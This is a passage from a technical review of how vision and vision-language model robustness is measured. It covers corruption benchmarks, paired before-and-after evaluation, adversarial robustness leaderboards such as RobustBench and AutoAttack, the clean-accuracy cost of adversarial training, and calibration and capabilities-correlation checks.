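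The relative score puts accurate models at a disadvantage. AlexNet already gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. A relative mCE a little above 100 is therefore weak evidence that a network has become more fragile. Still, accuracy doesn't explain everything. DenseNet-121, which has denser connections between its layers, has a clean error of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, yet its mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) are both lower. The relative score is useful for judging whether a new design does anything besides raise accuracy, but someone choosing a model for foggy roads should look at its actual error in fog.

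### Measuring damage without labels

Liu and colleagues tested six models with everyday image edits. These models output a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a label, so the team scored them by how far an embedding moves when the image changes. They scaled every embedding to length 1, which makes it a point on a sphere, and applied each edit at five evenly spaced strengths.

Liu and colleagues use three metrics for how far an image's embedding moves between versions of the image, each running from 0 (the embedding doesn't move) to 1. The first is (1 − cos θ) / 2, where θ is the largest angle between the embeddings of any two versions. The second is half the largest distance between two embeddings, which is the square root of the first metric and so adds no information. The third, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. Three embeddings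 120 degrees apart on a circle are as spread out as three points can be, but the first metric is only 0.75. DivergenceRadius is 1, which is why Liu and colleagues prefer it.

Real edits stay far below that limit, and which model does better depends on the edit. One comparison on ImageNet used a CLIP model and a model of the same size from DINO v2, a family that Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Under JPEG compression, the average DivergenceRadius was 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for DINO v2. Under defocus blur, the order reversed, with 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINO v2.

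The loss of accuracy also depended on the type of edit. A classifier built on CLIP scored 68.4% on clean ImageNet images, 59.0% under glass blur, 60.1% under defocus blur and 67.3% under contrast changes. One built on a larger DINO v2 model scored 86.6% on clean images, 82.9% under glass blur, 82.2% under defocus blur and 86.4% under contrast changes. These scores don't cleanly compare the two model families, because the CLIP classifier only matched images to class names, while the DINO v2 classifier had learned from labelled examples. On photographs of food, frost reduced accuracy the most for both, by 12.7 points for the CLIP classifier and 9.1 for the DINO v2 one.

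Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as DivergenceRadius rose. A team that has fitted this line on some labelled images can estimate the drop in accuracy on others without labelling them. But a model that gave every image the same embedding would score a perfect 0 and be useless, so the metric is only meaningful alongside an accuracy score.

Larger models are not reliably more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich did find larger models more robust, with the mCE falling from 73.4 for a smaller DenseNet to 66.4 for a larger one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the larger DINO v2 model was steadier than the smaller one, but larger CLIP models were mostly less steady. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) compared many networks in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* and concluded that scaling up adds little robustness for the computing it takes.

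### Comparing each image before and after

All these accuracy figures are totals, so they don't show changes in individual answers that cancel out. Paired evaluation compares the model's answers to each image before and after damage. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the pairs into five states. The last column gives a made-up example with 1,000 images.

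| State | Before damage | After damage | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | 680 |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | 120 |
| Correction | wrong | right | 40 |
| Persistent error | wrong | same wrong answer | 100 |
| Changed error | wrong | different wrong answer | 60 |

Accuracy on the 1,000 images falls from 80% to 72% because 120 correct answers become wrong (harmful flips) and 40 wrong answers become correct (corrections). Correctness changes for 160 images, or 16%, and the answer itself changes for 220, including 60 that were wrong both times. Another model could lose the same 8 points through 80 harmful flips and no corrections, and it would be much more predictable.

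The two accuracies alone give only a range for the number of harmful flips. With 800 of 1,000 images right before the damage and 720 after, between 520 (800 + 720 − 1,000) and 720 images are right both times, so there are between 80 and 280 harmful flips.

Even the five counts can miss important changes in what a system does if it acts only on confident answers. Suppose it acts at a confidence of 0.8 or more, and the model labels two images of the same class correctly, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6. After damage, it labels one correctly at 0.6 and the other wrongly at 0.8. Whichever image turns wrong, there is one harmful flip and one retained correct answer, so the counts are the same. If the 0.9 image stays right, the system no longer acts on that answer, and a car might hesitate. If that image turns wrong, the system acts on a mistake where it used to act on a correct answer, and a car might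 drive on when it shouldn't.

Wei and colleagues worked out how much each kind of summary narrows these possibilities. Once evaluators know how many images in each class the model gets right both before and after damage, the other counts don't further narrow the range for the number of usable answers lost. Those counts can narrow the range for the number of confident right answers that became confident wrong ones, and did so in 195 of 450 combinations of model and damage. Evaluators who keep a record for each image can count both numbers directly.

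### Vision-language models

Two recent tests apply the same idea to models that answer questions about pictures. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 such models on Bench-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions with 19 corruptions at five severities. They use four states because they don't separate the two kinds of repeated error. Across all models and corruptions, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by 7.2 points while correctness changed for 16.9% of answers, much as in the made-up example. Other question sets should give lower rates, since Sui and colleagues picked these questions from a pool of 4,000 partly because damage had changed the answers of three small models.

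On a multiple-choice question, a model that can no longer make out the picture will sometimes pick the right option by luck, so the corrections are not a sign of improvement. As damage grew heavier, answers that had been wrong improved somewhat on average, but answers that had been right worsened by more, which Sui and colleagues interpret as instability. They also found that where a right answer stayed right, the model's confidence in it fell by about two percentage points on average, a small loss that the answers themselves don't show.

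Absolute and relative scores again rank the models differently. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy of the 13 models on clean images, at 66.7%, but lost the most when the images were damaged, 11.5 points. Falcon2 lost only 4.0 points but started from 44.1%, so Qwen2.5-VL was still much more accurate on damaged images, at 55.2% compared with 40.1%.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models with 49 kinds of image change. They applied 42 of these at three severities and the other seven, such as turning the image upside down, at one fixed strength, for 133 settings in all. Their main results, which cover nine of the models, show that visible severity is a surprisingly poor predictor of harm. On MMBench, a set of general questions about pictures, darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur lowered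 them by 8.1. In the Qwen3-VL family, mild glass blur lowered scores by 7.0 points and severe glass blur by only 4.1. Severe upsampling, which enlarges the image and fills in the new pixels by interpolation, lowered the scores of all nine models by at least 26 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the models are sensitive to anything that disturbs local structure because they cut an image into small patches.

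In 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench, a milder setting did more harm than the next more severe one. On MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions, the figure was 56%. Some of this must be chance, because the two tests used only 869 and 532 questions and many of the differences are tiny. The glass-blur result is too large and too consistent across models to be chance, so a test at high severity alone can miss a weakness that mild damage exposes.

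Some of the changes may also alter the right answer. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, and inverting its colours makes a red car cyan, but Saxena and colleagues kept the original questions and answers. Part of the 10.1-point loss from inverted colours may therefore come from answers that no longer fit the images.

A model can also look robust because it hardly uses the picture. Saxena and colleagues checked this by removing the image altogether. That cost 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models could answer more of the questions from the text. They then express the harm as a share of what the picture contributes:

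share lost = (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image).

Severe upsampling removed 65.6% of the image's contribution on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, the smallest Qwen3-VL model lost only 7.1 points without any image, so damaging the image could remove little. Damage changed more of its answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which made the damage appear helpful. All 11 models are open-weight and fairly small, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

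### From synthetic damage to real cameras

In the 2020 comparison of 204 models, a model's robustness to synthetic corruptions was a weak predictor of its robustness to new photographs. But that comparison was between whole models, and synthetic damage could still help find the individual images that a given model will get wrong.

Wei and colleagues tested this on 44 classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet images that other researchers had rephotographed from a screen under 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings, and from paper prints under 162. They also made 18 damaged copies of each original by computer, using nine corruptions at two severities. For each model, they took the originals it classified correctly and averaged the probability it gave the right label over the damaged copies. They ranked the images by this average, treating the lowest as the riskiest, and evaluated the ranking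 on half of the images.

Suppose a team can rephotograph only a fifth of its images. A random fifth would contain about 20% of the failures. Under mild conditions (those where the models still averaged at least 40% accuracy), the choice of ranking made a clear difference.

| Riskiest 20% according to | Screen failures found | Print failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under synthetic damage | 67% | 45% |
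| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Probability under 18 geometric and tone changes | 60% | 37% |

The gain over clean confidence is useful but modest, and more than half of the print failures still lie outside the chosen fifth. The gain depends on the individual images, not only on their classes. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class, how often a failing image ranked as riskier than a surviving one fell from about 85% to 55% for screens and from about 80% to 58% for prints. Random ranking would give 50%.

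Under the most extreme print conditions, the ranking was no better than chance, at 51%. The benefit was also less consistent when the researchers used synthetic damage to predict a model's overall accuracy on the recaptures. They first explored the method on the same images they used to evaluate it, although the gain over clean confidence held up when they swapped the two halves of the data. People have not yet checked that the labels still fit the recaptured photographs, so some failures may be pictures in which nobody could recognise the object.

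These recaptures are photographs of flat screens or prints, and they varied the lighting and the camera but not the weather. Real fog hides distant pedestrians before near ones, but the algorithm that adds fog in ImageNet-C ignores distance. Dim light tends to cause noise and motion blur together, while ImageNet-C and Bench-C apply one kind of damage at a time. Wang and colleagues describe newer collections that address some of these gaps. ImageNet-3DCC uses the geometry of the scene, CCC combines corruptions in pairs, and ImageNet-C̄ adds ten corruptions that look as different as possible from the original ones. All three are still synthetic. The developers of a pedestrian detector could reasonably use artificial fog to decide which scenes to film first in real fog, but a low error in artificial fog is weak evidence that the detector will find people in real fog.

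## Measuring resistance to deliberately altered images

An adversarial example is an image altered to make a particular model give a wrong answer. An attacker finds one by searching through many small alterations, and the result often looks the same as the original photograph to a person. Fog, blur and compression, by contrast, damage an image in the same way whichever model classifies it. A test of resistance to adversarial examples has to find the worst alteration for each image, which is much harder than measuring average performance on a fixed set of corruptions.

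### The perturbation budget and robust accuracy

Testers first set a perturbation budget, which is the set of alterations they allow. Without a limit the test would be meaningless, because an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual budget, written ℓ∞ = 8/255, lets every number change by up to 8. On ImageNet the usual limit is 4.

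Another common budget, ℓ2 = 0.5, limits the overall size of the change. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may be at most 0.5. An attacker could change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2 steps out of 255, or change a single value by half its range.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every alteration in the budget:

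robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ].

Here Δ is the budget, δ is one permitted alteration, and 1[…] equals 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the formula takes the minimum, an image counts as a failure if a single permitted alteration makes the answer wrong, even if millions of others do not. Leaving the image unchanged is also within the budget, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.

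### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can try every permitted alteration. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Evaluators therefore run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful alteration. If the search succeeds, the model has certainly failed on that image. If it doesn't, there may be no harmful alteration, or the program may have missed one.

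Suppose 600 of 1,000 test images can be altered to fool a model, so its true robust accuracy is 40%. An attack that fools the model on 500 of these images gives a score of 50%, and one that fools it on 590 gives 41%. No attack can bring the score below 40%. Every published robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound, and a poor attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the same training method scores 51.31% under one common attack and 42.43% under a stronger one.

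Other methods prove, for a given image, that no alteration within the budget changes the answer. These give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but it is often far below the true value, especially for models not trained with such proofs in mind. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a score under attack of 32.64%, so the true value is known to within half a point. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

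### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. Many teams had tested their own defences with attacks and settings they chose themselves, and other researchers later broke several of these defences. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard, to test all models in the same way.

The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four search methods in turn, each on the images that survived the earlier ones. Three of the methods use full knowledge of the model, and the fourth uses only its outputs. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so a team can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. For almost all the models tested, it gave lower scores than the original papers had reported.

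The leaderboard excludes some kinds of model, such as those that answer partly at random, because such defences often make harmful alterations harder to find without removing them. The exclusion makes the scores more reliable, but it may also leave out a few defences that work.

AutoAttack can still miss many failures. The developers of one model had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that the method that used the least information had found many failures missed by methods that used more, which suggested that something was blocking those other searches. They repeated that method 30 times from different starting points, and the score fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when it detects this pattern, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest score anyone has found.

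### The record on CIFAR-10

Nearly all the leading models use adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for an alteration that makes the current model's error as large as possible, and then adjusts the model to give the right answer on the altered image. In symbols, it looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where L measures the error and E is the average over training images. With a typical ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary one.

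The table follows the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, as it stood in April 2026.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 59.53% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
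| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The rise from 44% to almost 74% is real progress on this test, whatever mix of computing, data and methods produced it. The 75.28% score is doubtful. It came from adding a component called MeanSparse to the 73.71% model after training. Under an attack adapted to that component, the combined model scored 73.10%, slightly below the original. The 2023 model rose from 71.07% to 72.08% with MeanSparse, then fell to 68.94% under the adapted attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a model that went from 42.67% to 44.78% and then to 42.25%. The apparent gain disappeared in all three cases, so 73.71% is the better-supported record on the leaderboard.

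Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher AutoAttack score in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their large vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. The model wasn't on the leaderboard in April 2026, and the MeanSparse results are a reason to test it with an adapted attack before treating its lead of about one point as settled.

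### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, so readers can't tell how much ordinary accuracy a developer gives up by choosing one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, worked this out for 186 robust models from four RobustBench leaderboards. The gap is

Δ_clean(m, r) = a_m − r,

where a_m is the clean accuracy of robust model m and r is the accuracy of an ordinary reference model. A negative gap is a cost. Bunzel reports robust accuracy alongside the gap and doesn't merge the two, because a single score would hide the trade-off.

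| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

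The gap to the best ordinary model includes the effect of everything that makes that model better, such as its size and design. The matched figures compare each robust model with an ordinary network of the same architecture, so they are closer to the accuracy lost through adversarial training itself. They are still rough, because for 94 of the 184 matched models, there was no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the exact architecture, and Bunzel used a related one. Without those 94 models, the mean gaps are −7.92, −4.04, −13.96 and −8.52.

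The CIFAR-100 figure changes most, and this seems to be at least partly due to a mistake. For the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, Bunzel gives a matched gap of 20.21 points. That implies a reference of 95.34%, exactly the figure used for the same related architecture on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network from the same family scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The gap of about 14 points is therefore more believable than the one of 17.5, though it comes from only ten models. Separately, the matched gaps are probably too small, because many of the top robust models were trained on millions of extra synthetic images, which tend to raise clean accuracy too, while most of the matched ordinary models were not.

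Bunzel also computed references from only those ordinary models that used no extra training data. The ImageNet reference is hard to accept. The best ordinary accuracy is 91.00% whether or not models with extra data are excluded, and it belongs to CoCa, which its own paper calls an "image-text foundation model", a type of model that learns from large collections of captioned images. To exclude models with extra data, Bunzel relied on a label from the website Papers with Code, and warns that the label may be unreliable. The exclusion also leaves the best scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 unchanged. On ImageNet, the gap to the median ordinary model (about −9.4 points) and the matched gap don't depend on how the website classified CoCa.

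The mean accuracy gap barely changes when each robust model is compared with the best ordinary model of its own year, which might seem a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, it goes from −12.01 to −11.92 points. The best ordinary accuracy had reached 99.37% by 2019 and 99.50% by 2020, where it stayed, so nearly every robust model has almost the same reference in either comparison. Only the 2018 model has a much lower reference, 93.57%, which reduces its gap from 12.4 to 6.4 points. On ImageNet, the mean gap goes from −17.88 to −17.76 points, because the reference had reached 91.00% by 2022 and at least half of the robust models date from then or later.

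Once ordinary models' accuracy has stopped rising, any gain in a robust model's clean accuracy narrows the gap between them. The mean gap on ImageNet fell from about 30 points for 2020 models to under 14 for 2024 models. Some of that drop may come from better adversarial training, but some may come from general improvements in network design that ordinary models already had.

Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks happen. If a robust model has 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% on attacked ones, and an ordinary model has 99.50% accuracy on clean images but fails on every attacked one, the robust model makes fewer mistakes only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images, since 5.82 / (5.82 + 73.71) = 0.073. This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. But attackers choose when to attack, and one wrong answer at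 a security gate may do more harm than a thousand wrong labels in a photo album.

Robust models can have lower clean accuracy and also poorer calibration, which is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Croce and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy differed by an average of about 21 percentage points for the robust CIFAR-10 models and 4 for an ordinary one, mostly because the robust models were underconfident. A simple rescaling of the confidence values removed much, but not all, of this difference.

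### When the altered image no longer fits its label

The 73.71% model came out of a study of how far adversarial training could go with more computing. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. They used networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and synthetic training images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the error under attack. For images of perfect quality, the formulas reduce to

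L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the fit supplies A, B, α, β and E. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Converted into accuracy, this predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

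All the experiments together used a little over 10²² operations, and the estimate of the computing needed extrapolates to almost a hundred million times that. It also assumes that training methods stay the same, and it covers only one family of networks on one dataset. The estimate is good evidence that improving robustness with the 2024 methods would take a very large amount of additional computing, but much weaker evidence of what better methods could achieve.

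To find out why accuracy might level off, the team looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three people and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The people did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals. If they had classified the other 7,371 altered images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%.

Some of the alterations changed what the picture showed. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some of these no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, for instance when a picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. In such cases the test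 counts the model's answer as an error even though most people would give the same answer.

The human study was small, with three participants, all from the research team. The 90.46% is probably a little too high, because people would make some mistakes on the other 7,371 images too. The attack was designed to fool the model, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack designed to fool them. The close match with the predicted 90% may be partly luck.

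The highest attainable score on the test still seems to be well below 100%. A robust accuracy of 74% is then about four fifths of what is attainable, and a score of 97% would suggest a weak attack or a model that had learned to agree with labels that no longer fit the images. Volkov and colleagues found a similar problem with wrong labels when they relabelled ImageNet's validation images. Invalid images are harder to remove from this test because the attack produces different ones for each model. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the score of the team's own model from 73.71% to 79.49%, but this correction can only help the model because the team checked only the images it had got wrong. A fair comparison would require human raters to check every model's altered images.

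### Measuring the chance of failure instead of the worst case

Robust accuracy treats an image with one harmful alteration the same as an image with billions of them. A camera doesn't choose its noise to do harm, so for many uses the more relevant quantity is how often a random alteration changes the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, call the chance that the answer stays right probabilistic robustness:

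PR(x, γ) = E over random δ of 1[f(x + δ) = y],

where γ is the largest change allowed to any colour value and δ comes from a chosen noise distribution. They tested 229 models on seven datasets. The table shows results for one mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, trained in four ways and tested with uniform random noise. A γ of 0.03 is close to the usual budget of 8/255, and 0.12 is about four times as large.

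| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise, γ = 0.03 | Noise, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| Adversarial, adapted for random noise | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

The ordinary model keeps 97.64% of its correct answers under small random noise and none under AutoAttack. The results differ because a harmful alteration has to change thousands of pixel values in a coordinated way, which random noise almost never does.

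Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves resistance to random noise "for free". The noise scores support this only in part, because they count only images that a model classified correctly without noise. Multiplying each score by the model's accuracy on clean images gives a rough estimate of the share of all images it classifies correctly. At γ = 0.03 this is about 93% for both the ordinary and the noise-trained model, and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At γ = 0.12 it is about 45% for the ordinary model, 66% for the noise-trained model and 80% for the adversarially trained one. The ordinary model is therefore the better choice for the small noise of a good camera, while a developer who expects heavy noise has reason to consider adversarial training. The adapted version does slightly better than standard adversarial training on both estimates, but each pass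 through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for the standard version and 3 for ordinary training.

An average over random noise can hide a few images that fail often. PRBench therefore also reports the share of correctly classified images that keep their label under at least 99% of the random alterations. This share is 89.82% for the ordinary model and 98.01% for the adversarially trained one. Both figures depend on the noise distribution, and no distribution can represent a person trying to cause a mistake, so security evaluations still need to measure the worst case.

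### Robust models don't necessarily categorise as people do

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust models have learned to see roughly as people do, as the altered images that fooled both people and a robust model might suggest. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four highly robust ImageNet models disagreed, with one favouring, say, "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

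On pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, each model matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the models agreed with them only about half the time.

The test's design partly explains the chance-level agreement. The two models in a pair always disagree, so a person's label always matches exactly one of them, and the average over all the models must be 50%. The informative result is that no model did much better than the others, although, according to the team's simulation, a model that categorised these pictures as people do could have reached about 86%.

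Tests on models that weren't used to create the pictures avoid this problem. Seventeen other robust models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that models with higher robust accuracy matched human choices more closely, but with only 17 models and eight kinds of object, they could have missed a modest relationship.

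This is consistent with the results of Bartoldson and colleagues, because adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of its training images, and Reznik and colleagues used pictures far outside that range. High robust accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model will give human-like answers to strange images.

### How well small pixel budgets represent real threats

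The usual test assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model and can change every pixel in the digital image, but only slightly. Few real attackers fit this description. A person with a sticker, for example, completely changes a small part of the scene and often knows little about the model. The test's limit on pixel changes excludes the sticker but allows the 727 alterations that made images unrecognisable or changed what they showed. The limit is therefore a poor measure of both what attackers can do and what people notice.

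Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in use. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, Meyers (2025) concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how systems cope with real attacks. Evidence is mixed on whether the benefits carry over to other kinds of change. Among CIFAR-10 models, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on new and corrupted images, but they often had higher clean accuracy too. In the 2020 comparison of 204 ImageNet models, which controlled for clean accuracy, robustness to deliberate alterations was almost uncorrelated with robustness to new photographs.

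Testing with more than one budget is a partial remedy. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that tests models under three kinds of pixel budget at several sizes, and argues that this reveals worst-case failures that a single budget hides. Testing this way makes it harder for developers to tune a model to one number, but all these budgets still limit changes to pixel values in a digital image, so they don't cover physical changes such as a sticker on a real object.

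The objection is stronger against using robust accuracy as a measure of security than against the test itself. The 8/255 budget has stayed the same since the early leaderboard entries, so scores from 2018 and 2024 are comparable, which is rare in this field. The test has also exposed defences that didn't work, including one whose published robust accuracy of 52.4% turned out to be at most 7.40%. A model that fails the test has a weakness that someone with access to its input could exploit. But passing is weak evidence that a model resists other attacks, so a carmaker worried about stickers on road signs has to test its detector on signs with stickers.

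## Checking whether a safety score only repeats the accuracy score

A new robustness test is worth running only if it reveals something that an accuracy score doesn't. Researchers can check this for one model by measuring its effective robustness, which compares its score on changed photographs with the score predicted from its standard accuracy. They can also check the test itself by running many models on it and seeing whether the models rank in the same order as they do on accuracy. If so, a good score on the test may show only that a model is accurate.

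### The capabilities correlation

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) turned this check into a standard procedure and applied it to dozens of tests, most of them for language models.

They first score a set of models on several ordinary tests of ability, such as exam questions and mathematics problems. They rescale each test so that the models' scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating. A method called principal component analysis then finds the weights for which the weighted total differs most from model to model. That total is the capability score:

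capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ Bᵢⱼ,

where Bᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on test j and wⱼ is the test's weight. For 26 chat models and 12 tests, this single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in all the scores.

Next, they run the same models on a safety test, reversing its scale if necessary so that a higher score means safer. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of scores. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank on capability and its rank on the safety test, n is the number of models, and no models tie, then

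capabilities correlation = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The correlation between two rankings is 100% if they are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, and the ability tests for chat models correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low.

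For vision models, the capability score was ImageNet accuracy alone. This is simpler but narrower than a combination of 12 tests. For example, a CLIP model that was never trained on ImageNet's labels may rank lower on ImageNet than it would on a broader set of tasks.

### Four results for vision models

Ren and colleagues checked two tests of what they call adversarial robustness and two measures of calibration. They describe all four as safety metrics, though none measures how often a system harms anyone.

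| Test | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 97.9% | 63 standard models |
| Gradient-based attack | −41.8% | 63 adversarially trained models and one ordinary one |
| Brier score | 98.5% | 27 standard models listed (44 according to the main text) |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 15.2% | the same models as for the Brier score |

ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. The 63 models tested on it range from old, small networks to large, recent ones, and include ten versions of ResNet-50 trained with techniques such as distorting or mixing the training images. Even with those versions included, the models ranked in almost the same order on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet. This agrees with the 2020 comparison of 204 models, in which robustness techniques had little effect on ImageNet-A scores once standard accuracy was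 taken into account.

The gradient-based attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error, within a limit of 8/255, which is twice the usual limit for ImageNet. The negative correlation means that models with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under attack. But 52 of the 64 models are versions of four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider forms of ResNet-50), and nearly all of these differ only in the kind and size of alteration they were trained to resist. The −41.8% correlation therefore mostly shows how clean accuracy and accuracy under attack change when a developer trains the same network more or less strongly against attacks.

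The calibration figures come from only 27 models, so an observed correlation of 15.2% is compatible with a true value from about −25% to 50%. The 98.5% correlation for the Brier score is so high that the small sample matters little.

### Calibration and the Brier score

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 800 of every 1,000 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Calibration matters for safety because many systems use confidence to determine whether to act, slow down or refer the decision to a person.

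Let c be the model's confidence in its chosen label, and a(c) the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The root-mean-square calibration error is

√E[(a(c) − c)²],

where E is the average over all answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

The Brier score measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. For K possible labels it is

E[(1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²],

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to label k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Lower is better. To explain why this score follows accuracy so closely, Ren and colleagues split it into two terms. Their split applies to a simpler version that looks only at the chosen label and averages (c − r)², where r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a given confidence c, a share a of the answers is right and contributes (1 − c)² each, and the rest contribute c² each.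 The average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a).

Averaged over all answers, the first term is the calibration term, which is the square of the calibration error above. The second is the refinement term, which doesn't depend on the stated confidence once the answers are grouped and shrinks as *a* approaches 100%.

Take two invented models, each of which gives the same confidence to every answer.

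| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Calibration term | 0.0004 | 0.0081 |
| Refinement term | 0.2100 | 0.0900 |
| Brier score | 0.2104 | 0.0981 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Model B's Brier score is less than half of Model A's, but its calibration error is more than four times as large. Model B's confidence implies an error rate of 1%, when its actual error rate is 10%. If a car's software acted on every answer with a confidence of at least 0.95, it would act on all of Model B's mistakes.

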